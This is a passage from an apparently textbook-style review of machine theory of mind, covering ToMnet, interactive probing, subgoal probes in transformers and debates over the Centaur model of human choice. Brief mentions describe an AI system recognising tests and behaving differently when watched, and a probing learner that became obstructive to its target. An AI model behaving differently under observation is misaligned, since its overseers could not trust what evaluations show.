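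The guarantees carry over less easily to trained networks, because they concern procedures that find the best-fitting reward. In the grid experiments, the researchers could check every candidate, since Giles and Chan's learner had only 25 and Hong and colleagues' had 64. A network adjusts millions of weights in small steps, and these proofs do not guarantee that it reaches the same answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes behavioural misspecification, where the target does not choose as the model assumes, from statistical misspecification, where the learner's functions cannot represent the right answer. A trained network may have both problems, and its wrong forecasts alone are not enough to determine which one caused them.

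The bound of Hong and colleagues is also hard to apply to a network, because the bound compares the target's true policy with a written-down assumed policy. A network's assumptions about how people choose, if it has any, are spread across its weights. Networks that predict choices directly need not represent a reward. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's decisions in psychology experiments, is one such network.

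The proofs also do not describe what happens over training. The rates that Abdel Sadek and colleagues derive show how an estimate improves as a fixed procedure receives more observations of one target. They do not predict whether a network will start to represent goals before beliefs, or whether it will keep either as training continues.

Finally, the theory usually assumes that the target behaves the same whoever is watching. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that results on identifying rewards typically rely on this assumption, which fails for an AI system that can recognise when it is being tested. If Mira skips her coffee whenever she knows that the programs are recording her, six months of recordings will wrongly suggest that she doesn't drink coffee.

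## Networks trained to predict the actions of artificial agents

ToMnet, a neural network that Rabinowitz and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2018, bases its assumptions about how an agent will choose on the other agents in its training data. The researchers trained it on short recordings of many different agents to predict what each would do next, without building in a rule that agents pursue goals or that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Because the agents were artificial, the researchers knew each one's policy, rewards and field of view, and could check the predictions against them.

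### How ToMnet works

The targets move around 11-by-11-square mazes with walls and coloured objects. At each step a target moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. ToMnet receives recordings of some of the target's past episodes, and in the harder experiments also the current episode up to some moment. Its input covers the whole maze, even when the target sees only part of it, but leaves out the target's rewards and identity.

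ToMnet consists of three networks that train together. The character network turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up to summarise lasting traits, such as the target's favourite object. The mental state network summarises the current episode so far. The prediction network combines both summaries with the current state of the maze. It outputs a probability for each action, a probability that the target will take each object, and a map of the squares the target is likely to visit. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes two later systems, Trait-ToM and ToMnet-G, with the same three parts.

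The training loss for the next action is −ln π̂(a), where π̂(a) is the probability that ToMnet gave to the action the target took. A prediction of 90% for that action gives a loss of 0.11, and a prediction of 10% gives a loss of 2.30. On average, this loss equals the target's unpredictability plus the KL divergence between the target's policy and the prediction, so reducing the loss reduces the divergence. The losses for the objects and the map are similar, and all three have equal weight. None of them includes a term for identifying a goal or a belief.

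### Random agents and the best possible prediction

The simplest targets have no goals and ignore the maze. Each chooses among five actions with fixed probabilities, which Rabinowitz and colleagues drew from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's parameter α controls how unequal the probabilities are. At α = 0.01 a typical target takes the same action almost every time, while at α = 3 its actions vary much more.

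For such a population, Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction. If *n* of the *N* actions observed so far were "left", the probability that the next is also "left" is

(n + α)/(N + 5α).

With no observations, the Bayes-optimal probability that a target's next move is to the left is 20%. Observing one move to the left raises it to 96% in the first population but only to 25% in the second. After five observed moves, all to the left, it is 99% in the first and 40% in the second. The researchers trained a separate ToMnet for each population on 1,000 targets, showing it between zero and ten past actions of each target. Each network's predictions came to approximate the Bayes-optimal ones. The researchers call this result unsurprising, since earlier work had shown that networks trained in this way can learn such inference.

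Each ToMnet network predicted new agents best when they came from the population it had trained on. An ideal predictor trained on agents that nearly always repeat themselves would, after seeing one move to the left, be 96% sure of a second. For an agent from the other population, the correct probability was 25%. Training on both populations together helped, because ToMnet learned to work out which kind of agent it was observing. If the two kinds are equally common, an agent that repeats its first move has a 79% chance of being the repetitive kind, and one that changes its move has a 5% chance. Mixed training helps only with the kinds of agent included in the mixture.

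### Agents with goals

The next targets planned their routes. Each got most of its reward from one of four objects, lost a little reward with every step, and took the best route. ToMnet received up to ten snapshots of a target, each showing one move in a different maze, and predicted its behaviour in a new maze. Predictions improved with the number of snapshots. They were better than chance even with no snapshots, because all targets in this population shared some behaviour, such as moving out of corners. When the researchers limited the character summary to two numbers, targets with the same favourite object had similar summaries, although none of the training losses used the favourite as a label.

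In one version, a fifth of the targets received a penalty 50 times as large for each step, so they usually took the nearest object. After seeing a single past episode in which the target made a long detour to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again. If the target had instead taken the nearest object, ToMnet leaned towards predicting that it would take whatever was nearest. A short trip alone does not show whether the target prefers that object or is avoiding extra steps, but ToMnet could make a good guess because it had learned in training how often each occurs.

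Rabinowitz and colleagues then used targets that were themselves neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning to reach a star and then a favourite object. Some were blind, some saw a window of five by five squares but had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others of the same three kinds. Each group came from a different set of 30 separately trained networks, which the researchers expanded to 120 agents by switching the colours of the objects.

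| Information available to ToMnet | Next-action loss, held-out agents | Object loss, held-out agents |
|---|---|---|
| Current maze only | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Maze and mental state summary | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Maze and character summary | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Maze and both summaries | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Both, with another agent's mental state summary | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| Both, with another agent's character summary | 1.69 | 0.78 |

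A loss of 0.73 corresponds to a typical probability of 48% for the correct action, compared with 33% for a loss of 1.12. The full ToMnet's loss was 0.72 for agents from the training set, so it predicted new agents almost as well. The last two rows of the table report a simple causal intervention. When ToMnet was given another agent's character summary, its action predictions were worse than assigning equal probability to all five actions, which gives a loss of 1.61. The prediction network therefore uses the summary, but swapping the whole summary does not show which traits matter.

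The researchers found it hard to see structure in the eight-number summaries, but a clearer pattern appeared when they penalised the amount of information a summary carried. Two of the numbers encoded the kind of agent and two encoded its favourite object. The summaries of blind agents did not specify a favourite, because these agents' behaviour does not reveal one. The summaries also separated the memoryless agents into those that follow walls on their left and those that follow walls on their right, a division the researchers had not known about.

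### The gridworld false belief test

For the false belief test, the targets had a memory and could see two squares in every direction. Whenever a target stepped on the star, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly swap places. A target that was too far away to see the swap kept the same policy at its next step, as if its favourite object were still in the old place. ToMnet trained on 40 of these agents and was tested on 40 held-out ones, with four past episodes of each.

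The researchers then set up a scene like the story of Sally and Anne. The target sees its favourite blue object, has to walk away from it to reach the star, and would then normally turn back. By lengthening the walk, the researchers could make a swap happen out of the target's sight. They measured how much the swap reduced the target's probability of turning back. A visible swap, which served as the true belief control, reduced it sharply, and an unseen swap had no effect. ToMnet predicted both results, even though its input always included the swap.

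Rabinowitz and colleagues also examined swaps in ordinary mazes, comparing action probabilities with and without each swap. ToMnet correctly predicted that nearby swaps would change the target's behaviour more than distant ones. But it did not learn that the effect drops off sharply beyond two squares, and it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. It also predicted that misled targets would correct their course later.

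In a further experiment, the targets also output an estimate of each object's location, and ToMnet learned to predict these estimates from the targets' movements. This required the true estimates as training labels, and such labels are much harder to get from people. The estimates also came from a separate output that did not affect the targets' actions.

### Did the training data contain the answer?

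*Mind the gap* (Aru et al., 2023) discusses the challenges of deep learning approaches to theory of mind. One challenge for ToMnet is that its training data may have contained everything it needed to pass the test. The recordings came from the same kind of maze as the test and included swaps that the targets did not see. ToMnet could therefore have learned that distant changes have little effect on behaviour, without representing what any target believed.

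The best reply to the objection that ToMnet memorised how agents respond to swaps is a control experiment by Rabinowitz and colleagues. They trained another ToMnet on the same agents in mazes without swaps, and its predictions about swaps followed qualitatively the same pattern. This second network had never seen a swap, so it can't have memorised how agents respond to one.

This weakens the objection without removing it. A learner could still pick up a rule about distance from recordings without swaps, because these also show targets ignoring objects they have not come near. For agents that all see two squares ahead, a rule that they ignore distant objects and a rule that they ignore objects out of sight give the same predictions, so the test can't distinguish between them.

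An experiment with mixed fields of view is more informative. An agent with a nine-by-nine window can see a swap three squares away, but one with a three-by-three window cannot. ToMnet had to infer each target's window from its past episodes, and it predicted that agents with larger windows would respond to more distant swaps. A single distance rule could not do this. A rule with a different range for each target could, but it would already be a model of how far each target can see. Showing that ToMnet also tracks beliefs would require scenes where a target's distance from an object does not indicate what it knows about the object. For example, the target could watch a swap from close by and then walk away, or stand next to an object that a wall hides from it.

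### Measuring distances between policies

Prediction accuracy does not show whether a learner recognises that two agents are alike, which matters when it meets a new one. Jiang, Yu and Lu (2021), in *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling*, train a network to arrange its summaries of opponents so that similar policies lie close together. For opponents *i* and *j*, with summaries **z** and policies π, the loss is

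(‖**z**ᵢ − **z**ⱼ‖ − d(πᵢ, πⱼ))².

Here *d* measures how different the two policies are. For discrete actions, it is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the frequencies of joint actions (the learner's move together with the opponent's). The network computes each summary only from what the learner observes.

In one test, the learner had to push a ball back towards a central point while an opponent pulled it away at a fixed angle. The learner had trained against four opponents, including one that pulled at −90° and one at 0°. The network placed a new opponent that pulled at −45° near those two. A learner that used the network's summaries of opponents earned more reward against new opponents than one whose summaries came from predicting opponents' actions. The second learner did about as well early in training, but its reward later fell. The experiment measured reward, not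 prediction accuracy, so the fall may reflect worse play rather than a worse model of the opponents.

The distance can also fail to distinguish different policies, because it averages over situations. Suppose one defender goes left when the attacker is near and right when it is far, and another does the opposite. If both situations are equally common and the learner acts the same way in each, the joint-action frequencies are identical, so the distance between the two opposite policies is zero.

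### Probing the target

ToMnet learns by watching its targets without intervening. *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (Shu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) lets the learner change the situation and observe the response. In the simplest task, the target walks through the nearest gap in a wall. If the gap never moves, a passive learner sees only one path and may memorise it. A learner that can remove a block from the wall can make the target take a new path, which shows that the target was looking for the nearest gap.

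The learner keeps a running summary **m** of the target's behaviour and trains it by predicting the target's actions. A separate probing policy receives the reward ‖**m**ₜ − **m**ₜ₋₁‖², which is larger when its actions change the summary more. The summary network's weights stay fixed while the probing policy is updated, so the policy cannot increase its reward by altering the network.

Shu and colleagues trained every learner in a narrow range of settings, such as a single layout or a single list of numbers to sort. They then removed the learner and tested its predictions in new settings. The probing learner predicted most accurately. They also used each learned model to perform the target's task.

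| Task | Trained probing | Random probing | Passive observation (ToMnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing through a gap | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Maze with doors and tools | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Putting two blocks together | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sorting numbers | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0 |

Probes do not always need to be carefully chosen. In the sorting task, changing digits at random produced enough variety, whereas random moves in a maze rarely affected the target's plans. ToMnet's low scores reflect its narrow training as much as the method, since Rabinowitz and colleagues had trained it on many different mazes. Probing is most useful when the data would otherwise lack variety. Bellot and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is because a learner can forecast a target confidently only in situations that resemble some it has already observed.

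Probing also hinders the target. The learner is rewarded for anything that makes the target change its plans, and it became obstructive without being told to. In the maze, it learned to put doors in the target's way at the right moments and even to block its path for a while. The method also assumes that the target always reveals its skills and intentions truthfully, so it would be less reliable with a target that recognised the probes and hid its aims.

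### Which property of a partner is worth representing

In all these systems, a designer must decide what the learner should predict about the target. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one choice works best everywhere. Its system, MIX, separately trains four encoders to predict the opponents' next actions, the opponents' current observations, the future state of the game, and the learner's own future reward. Another network combines the encoders' outputs, using weights trained to improve the learner's play.

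The best property to represent depended on the game. The researchers estimated each encoder's influence from how sensitive the combined summary was to it. Future reward ranked first in two of the four games. In Kuhn poker, a simplified two-player game, the opponent's observations and the future state mattered more, because the main task is inferring a hidden card. Each encoder used alone performed poorly in at least one game. MIX generally matched or beat earlier methods with a fixed choice of property, though a method that predicts future states did slightly better against new opponents in one version of a food-gathering game.

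Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested whether a summary learned by predicting an agent's own future reward also contains information about its opponent. They trained a linear probe to identify the opponent from this summary. In the three games where they tried this, the probe did well above chance on held-out episodes. It also did better than the same probe on an untrained encoder, which is a useful control because even random weights preserve some information about the input.

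A learner needs much less information to identify an opponent from a familiar set than to know its goals. A summary that predicts the learner's reward can also omit anything about the opponent that does not currently affect that reward. If Mira's colleague cares only about avoiding a queue at the coffee machine, he needs to predict when she will be there. Her reasons for going become relevant only when the machine moves, and by then his summary may have left them out. The results of Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues therefore show which information helps a learner play a given game, but different information may carry over to a new one.

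### Hidden goals in sequence models

The networks described so far had a separate part for modelling the other agent. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, look for goals in an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it from scratch on recordings of expert agents moving around a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured squares. Each expert had to complete three subgoals in a fixed order, and each subgoal was to visit a particular pair of colours one after the other. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or subgoals. The network learned mainly to predict the next action, and some runs added a small loss for predicting the next observation.

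The researchers froze checkpoints from between 16,000 and 256,000 training steps and trained linear probes on each layer to identify the expert's current subgoal. Probe accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network's six layers, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic because an expert's first few moves may fit several subgoals. As an episode continued and evidence built up, the probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal.

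Longer training reduced probe accuracy only near the output layer, and only in networks trained for more than 100,000 steps. The evidence for this decline is limited because the study tested only two checkpoints beyond that point, at 128,000 and 256,000 steps. The decline does not show that the network stopped representing goals. A plausible explanation is that the last layer only has to produce the next action, and further training adapts it more closely to that task.

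Interventions support this reading. For each subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small linear change to the activations, **e** → **e** + U**e**, where **e** is the list of activations at one layer and U is a learned matrix, without altering the network's own weights. Applying a subgoal's change at the right time made the network pursue that subgoal. The network could then complete a task with six subgoals instead of three, even though the training recordings contained none of that task's steps from one subgoal to the next. The changes worked best in the middle of the network. Networks that had originally been trained for longer generally did better on these new tasks, the opposite of the trend in the output-layer probes.

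These changes relied on subgoal labels, so training them could have supplied some of the structure. The researchers therefore trained a second network to discover its own changes without labels, and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. When they used one of this network's codes to send the robot to a chosen colour partway through an episode, the success rate rose from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never occurred in that order in training, it rose from 10% to 24%. These effects are modest, but they show that the network can use goals in combinations that were absent from its training.

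The learner in this study also differs from ToMnet in that it predicts the expert's next action and then acts on its own predictions. The same activations could therefore represent the expert's goal or the network's own plan, and neither the probes nor the interventions can distinguish the two. Testing this would require a learner whose goal differs from that of the agent it predicts.

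## Models trained to predict human choices

People are harder to model than the agents in ToMnet's mazes because researchers can't look up a person's true policy. They can still record people's choices and score the probability that a network gave to each one. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) does this across 160 psychology experiments with a single fine-tuned language model, Centaur. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built. Critics replied that it had mostly learned patterns in the sequence of people's choices and ignored the tasks.

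### Psych-101 and the training of Centaur

The training data, Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Many of the experiments are bandit tasks, in which a participant repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Others test memory, category learning or planning over several steps. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text, starting with the instructions and then listing what the participant saw, chose and received on each trial. In one experiment, the text describes a tree's leaves and branches, the key the participant pressed to plant or reject it, and the resulting points.

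Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Binz and colleagues kept those weights fixed and trained small extra matrices, equal to 0.15% of the model's size. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input **X** by its weights **W**, the same layer of Centaur computes **XW** + α**XL**₁**L**₂, where **L**₁ and **L**₂ are the thin trained matrices and α sets their influence. The loss counted only the human responses, so training did not reward predicting the wording of the instructions. The researchers made one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting.

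### How well Centaur predicts

Binz and colleagues trained their model on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They score it by its average loss, using the same loss that ToMnet minimises for actions, so lower is better. Giving two options equal probability scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
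| Two-step task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For held-out participants, Centaur's score corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models.

The other rows show whether this carries over to new experiments. The two-step task measures whether people plan ahead or just repeat whatever earned a reward last time. Psych-101 includes a version about spaceships in search of treasure, and the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The third row comes from Maggie's farm, which adds a third option to a two-option bandit task. Psych-101 had no three-option bandits, though it had some with more options. The researchers kept logical reasoning out of the training data entirely. Centaur also scored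 better than Llama in six further experiments, though in one, a long sequence of decisions, the difference could have been due to chance.

Centaur's lead over the cognitive models is harder to interpret than its lead over Llama. The cognitive models used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur received each participant's earlier choices and could adapt to that person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that psychologists normally fit such models to individuals. On Maggie's farm, the cognitive model also took its parameters from the two-option game, and its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 for guessing among three options. Some of Centaur's lead may therefore come from being compared with misspecified models of human choice.

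### Removing the instructions

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the task. They took the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best and altered the text in three ways. In the instruction-free condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the trial-by-trial record. In the context-free condition, they kept only the choices, a series of key presses. In the misleading condition, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J wherever a choice was due, regardless of the surrounding text. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* wrongly gives the order as "Please choose option A".) Altered false belief tests similarly change a story so that a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

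Liu and Ding reasoned that a model that understood the tasks would score around chance in the first two conditions and always predict J in the third. Centaur did neither. It still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of them it also beat a Llama model that had the intact instructions. When given only the key presses, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks.

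On every task, Centaur predicted people's choices significantly better with the original text than in any altered condition. Liu and Ding accept that it remains sensitive to context, and suggest that the original text may help because it resembles the training data. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

Their results don't fully support this. Even with the instructions deleted, a reader could work out the task in the tree experiment from a few lines of the record, which gives the points a participant got for rejecting a tree and the points they would have got for planting it. Liu and Ding added the misleading condition to deal with this problem, but Centaur has to predict the participant, not obey the order to press J. A reader who understood the order perfectly would predict J on the first trial but soon stop, because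 the record shows that the participant often presses other keys. Those first few predictions would barely affect an average over the whole session, so it would be fairer to compare the first choices alone.

Live Science asked the researchers who published Centaur in *Nature* about these results but had received no response by publication. When Centaur came out, Binz said it "needs to be externally validated by the research community" (Whalen, *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*).

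### Earlier choices as a shortcut

The context-free result is more troubling because a list of key presses contains no task to understand. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found the same effect when they separated task information from choice history. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text contained no task information, but did worse than them on other tasks when the choice history was removed. They attribute much of Centaur's advantage to the way people's choices depend on their own previous choices.

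A person's earlier choices can help a predictor by revealing habits, such as pressing the same key repeatedly, and traits, such as risk aversion. A predictor that uses only the habits is fitting patterns in the choices, whereas one that infers risk aversion from earlier gambles has learned something about the person.

For two experiments, one on risky gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later, Binz and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given how inconsistent people are. Centaur exceeded this estimate, which was possible because the standard method ignores patterns across trials. When the researchers showed Centaur each choice on its own, it predicted as well as the specialised cognitive models but no better. Its lead in these two experiments therefore came from the participant's earlier trials.

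Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way, then removed information in steps across 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln *k* − L_altered) / (ln *k* − L_original),

where *k* is the number of options and L is the average loss with the altered or original text. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

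| Text given to the models | Advantage retained (R) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with stimuli and outcomes replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and choice history only | −0.26 |

The first step agrees with Liu and Ding, since deleting the instructions barely lowers accuracy. The second step, which is new, keeps the layout of every trial and all the choices, so a model that relied on these would have kept its accuracy. The models instead did worse than guessing, so they had been using what participants saw and were told. Xie and Zhu's result held on the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average across all 27 tasks.

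The negative values make the size of the loss hard to judge. An ideal predictor that lost information would do no worse than guessing. These models made confident mistakes on text unlike their training data, so the figures combine the effect of lost information with errors caused by unfamiliar input. Training a separate model on choice histories alone would measure more directly how much those histories can predict.

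Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the earlier trials. The predictions hardly changed in an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three objects, since the order of those trials carries no information. They did change in an experiment where each offer of money depends on the previous answer. Both results are consistent with the model having learned how each task works, although there was only one experiment of each kind.

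### Letting Centaur make its own choices

Namazova and colleagues raise the separate problem that a model can predict each next choice well without being able to behave like a person. For example, an idealised participant might choose the left slot machine for 50 trials while it pays, then the right one for 50 trials after the payouts reverse. A model that repeats the participant's last choice with 99% probability has an average loss of about 0.06, which looks excellent. But if the model played by itself, it would switch about once in 100 trials, at a random moment, regardless of what the machines paid. Ordinary scoring doesn't reveal this because every prediction starts from the participant's real choices.

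The researchers therefore fed Centaur's own choices back to it. In a game like this one, where the better machine paid off 80% of the time until the reversal, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Untuned Llama predicted the target, a simulated learner, less accurately than Centaur did, but reversed its own choices more like the target did. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them.

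Binz and colleagues had run such simulations too, with better results. On the horizon task, their Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points to people's 52.78 and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Binz and colleagues looked at total reward and fitted exploration parameters, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how the share of optimal choices changed over the trials. A model can earn a human-like total without choosing as people do, but this does not fully explain why only one team found human-like exploration.

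Another of Binz and colleagues' simulations is harder to explain by habit. Participants in the original study predicted either other people's moves in four economic games or the moves of an artificial agent with matched statistics. They predicted the human moves more accurately, and so did Centaur, with 64% accuracy for human moves and 35% for artificial ones. A learner that relied only on the matched statistics would have scored about the same on both.

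### Prediction and explanation

Some critics think that Centaur would explain nothing about the mind even if it had passed every test so far. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and Centaur proposes none. Established theories such as ACT-R and Soar all rule out some behaviour, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn to predict such memories as readily as real ones if they were in its data. Orr and colleagues also argue that bad predictions would not refute any particular idea about people, because the fault might lie in the data, the fine-tuning, the architecture or any of 70 billion weights. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, share the complaint that Centaur offers no theory, though both groups value Psych-101 as a resource.

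In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like performance. To show that such performance is easy to achieve, they gave other language models retrieved information about the two-step task without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

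Critics sometimes attack a stronger claim than the *Nature* paper makes. Orr and colleagues note that its preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that Binz and colleagues weakened this claim for publication. The published version presents a general predictor as a step towards a theory and supports this with a worked example.

In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the participants' choices. One explanation it gave was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this strategy outperformed the three in the original study but did much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on the Akaike information criterion, which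 rewards fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better).

The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two rules. The first counts good ratings equally, and the second halves the weight from each expert to the next. Suppose that, of four experts, only the best likes product A and only the two least reliable like product B. The first rule gives A 1 and B 2, while the second gives A 1 and B 0.375. If the second rule has weight σ, A scores 1 and B scores 0.375σ + 2(1 − σ), so A wins when σ is above about 0.62. The revised model scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone can read its assumptions.

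The researchers used Centaur to find choices that were predictable but unexplained, then supplied the explanation themselves, which is good evidence that prediction can help with explanation. The method works only if the predictor is right for relevant reasons. If Centaur had predicted those choices from a participant's key-pressing habits, the researchers would have looked for a rule about experts that did not exist. The history shortcut therefore matters even to someone who only wants a tool. Oh and Gobet similarly recommend using their own models to estimate how much behaviour a theory could still explain, but only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

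### Transfer to reading code

In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on tasks very different from slot machines. They used nine earlier studies in which programmers had read code and then predicted its output, rated its readability or looked for errors. Centaur's average loss was 1.63 and Llama's was 1.85. Centaur did significantly better in seven studies, one showed no clear difference, and Llama did slightly better in the last. The overall effect was small, at 0.17 standard deviations.

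The researchers then removed the code, the task description or the earlier trials with their responses. Removing the earlier trials widened Centaur's lead over Llama to 0.43 standard deviations, while removing the code or the description narrowed it to about 0.13. Centaur's advantage on these tasks therefore does not come from choice history. Some of it may come from familiarity with the answer format, because the lead also grew sharply when the researchers removed all three. Most of the studies called for single-character answers, which are common in Psych-101.

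Nearly half of the responses were readability ratings from a single study, so the average reflects people's opinions of code as much as their understanding of it. In the three studies that used code patterns known to mislead human readers, Llama gained more from seeing the code than Centaur did, even though a model of how people think should be especially useful there. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that Centaur's training data may not cover the kind of thinking these patterns require.

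### Controls for a claim to have modelled people

Testing a model only on held-out participants is too weak, because new people doing a familiar experiment behave much like the earlier ones. A stronger test uses new kinds of experiment and compares the tuned model with the best untuned one available. When Oh and Gobet did this, all fourteen of their tuned models beat the best untuned model on Psych-101, but only three did so on eighteen new experiments. Those experiments came from Psych-201, a larger collection of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, described in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). Model size had little effect on familiar experiments but a large effect on new ones, so some of the carry-over credited to training on human choices may come from the underlying language model.

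To claim that a network models a particular person, researchers also need to show that its predictions depend on that person's record. They cannot test this across tasks with Psych-101, because it does not link the same participant's data across experiments. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people each complete up to six of twelve tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. When the two tasks were of different types, the model scored 0.787 on bandit tasks for held-out participants, compared with Centaur's 0.828, and 0.720 on choices involving risk or delay, compared with 0.802 (lower is better). The gains depended on giving the model the right person's behaviour, much as ToMnet's predictions depended on the right agent's character summary. A habit of repeating one key is unlikely to explain them, because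 the tasks differ. But the gains are small, and an untuned language model reached 0.735 on the risk and delay choices.

Two further controls apply to claims about people in general and to claims about one person. First, the model should lose most of its accuracy when a task's content is masked but its layout is kept. Second, the model should still behave like its target when it has only the model's own earlier choices to build on. Centaur-style models do well on the first control, at least in familiar experiments. The evidence for Centaur on the second is mixed, and its failure to switch after a reversal is the kind of error that Mira's trip-counter made when the coffee machine moved.

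## What reward-trained agents come to represent about their partners

Researchers trained ToMnet and Centaur to predict other agents' choices, so training directly favoured learning about those agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for doing a task, so a partner matters only as far as it affects that reward. The agent might come to represent the partner's goals or abilities because doing so helps with the task, or it might just learn habits that suit its training partners.

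To find out what a reward-trained agent represents about its partner, researchers train the agent on reward alone and then probe its activations for facts about the partner. Other designers build partner modelling in from the start. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, trains a separate network on labels such as whether a partner intends to pick up an onion. In probing studies, researchers use such labels to train only the probe and keep the agent's weights fixed.

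### Reading a partner's destination

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment of this kind. Three agents move around a flat space with three landmarks. Each agent needs to cover a different landmark, but nobody assigns them. The agents share a reward that falls with the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent and with every collision. Each agent receives 14 numbers giving its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network has two hidden layers and no memory.

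Matiisen and colleagues trained agents for 100,000 episodes, then recorded another 4,000 episodes of 25 time steps each. For each time step, they trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would cover at the end of the episode. On held-out episodes, probes of the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Their accuracy was above chance even at the first time step and rose over the episode. Probes of the second layer were less accurate, and probes of the network's output did no better than random noise. The researchers suggest that the second layer is mainly devoted to choosing an action and loses some of the other information.

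As an observation baseline, the researchers also trained a probe on the 14 input numbers, and it did worse than the probe on the first layer. The difference shows that the network has rearranged the information in the inputs into a form that a linear classifier can read. The first layer can't contain any new information, because the network computes it from those 14 numbers.

Suppose a partner stands between two landmarks, A and B, and usually goes to the nearer one. A step to the right brings the partner closer to A if A is on the right, but further from A if A is on the left. A linear probe has to give the partner's position one fixed weight, which will be wrong in one of the two cases. A hidden layer might rearrange this information by computing which landmark is nearer, and the probe can then decode the answer.

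An agent looking for a free landmark has good reason to compute which landmark is nearest to each agent, so its network may represent only these distances and nothing about its partners' goals. A predictor given only the distances would be a more demanding baseline than the raw observations. If predictions from the first layer also beat that baseline, the network would have to be using something else about how its partners choose.

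### When fixed habits inflate the score

Matiisen and colleagues could not get a meaningful probe score from agents trained in the standard way, because these agents had come to favour particular landmarks. In one training run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes where the three agents covered all the landmarks, so a probe that ignored the activations and always predicted "landmark 3" would have scored 99% on those episodes. The researchers therefore took their scores of 50–70% from agents trained under a modified scheme, which shuffled the agents' order in every episode so that none could rely on a fixed division of the landmarks.

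They then tested how the standard agents coped with unfamiliar partners by pairing one trained agent with two simple programs that each went straight to a fixed landmark, whatever the others did. The trained agent only had to go to the remaining landmark. The table gives the share of episodes in which all three landmarks were covered, in the same training run.

| Landmark left free | With agent 1 | With agent 2 | With agent 3 |
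|---|---|---|---|
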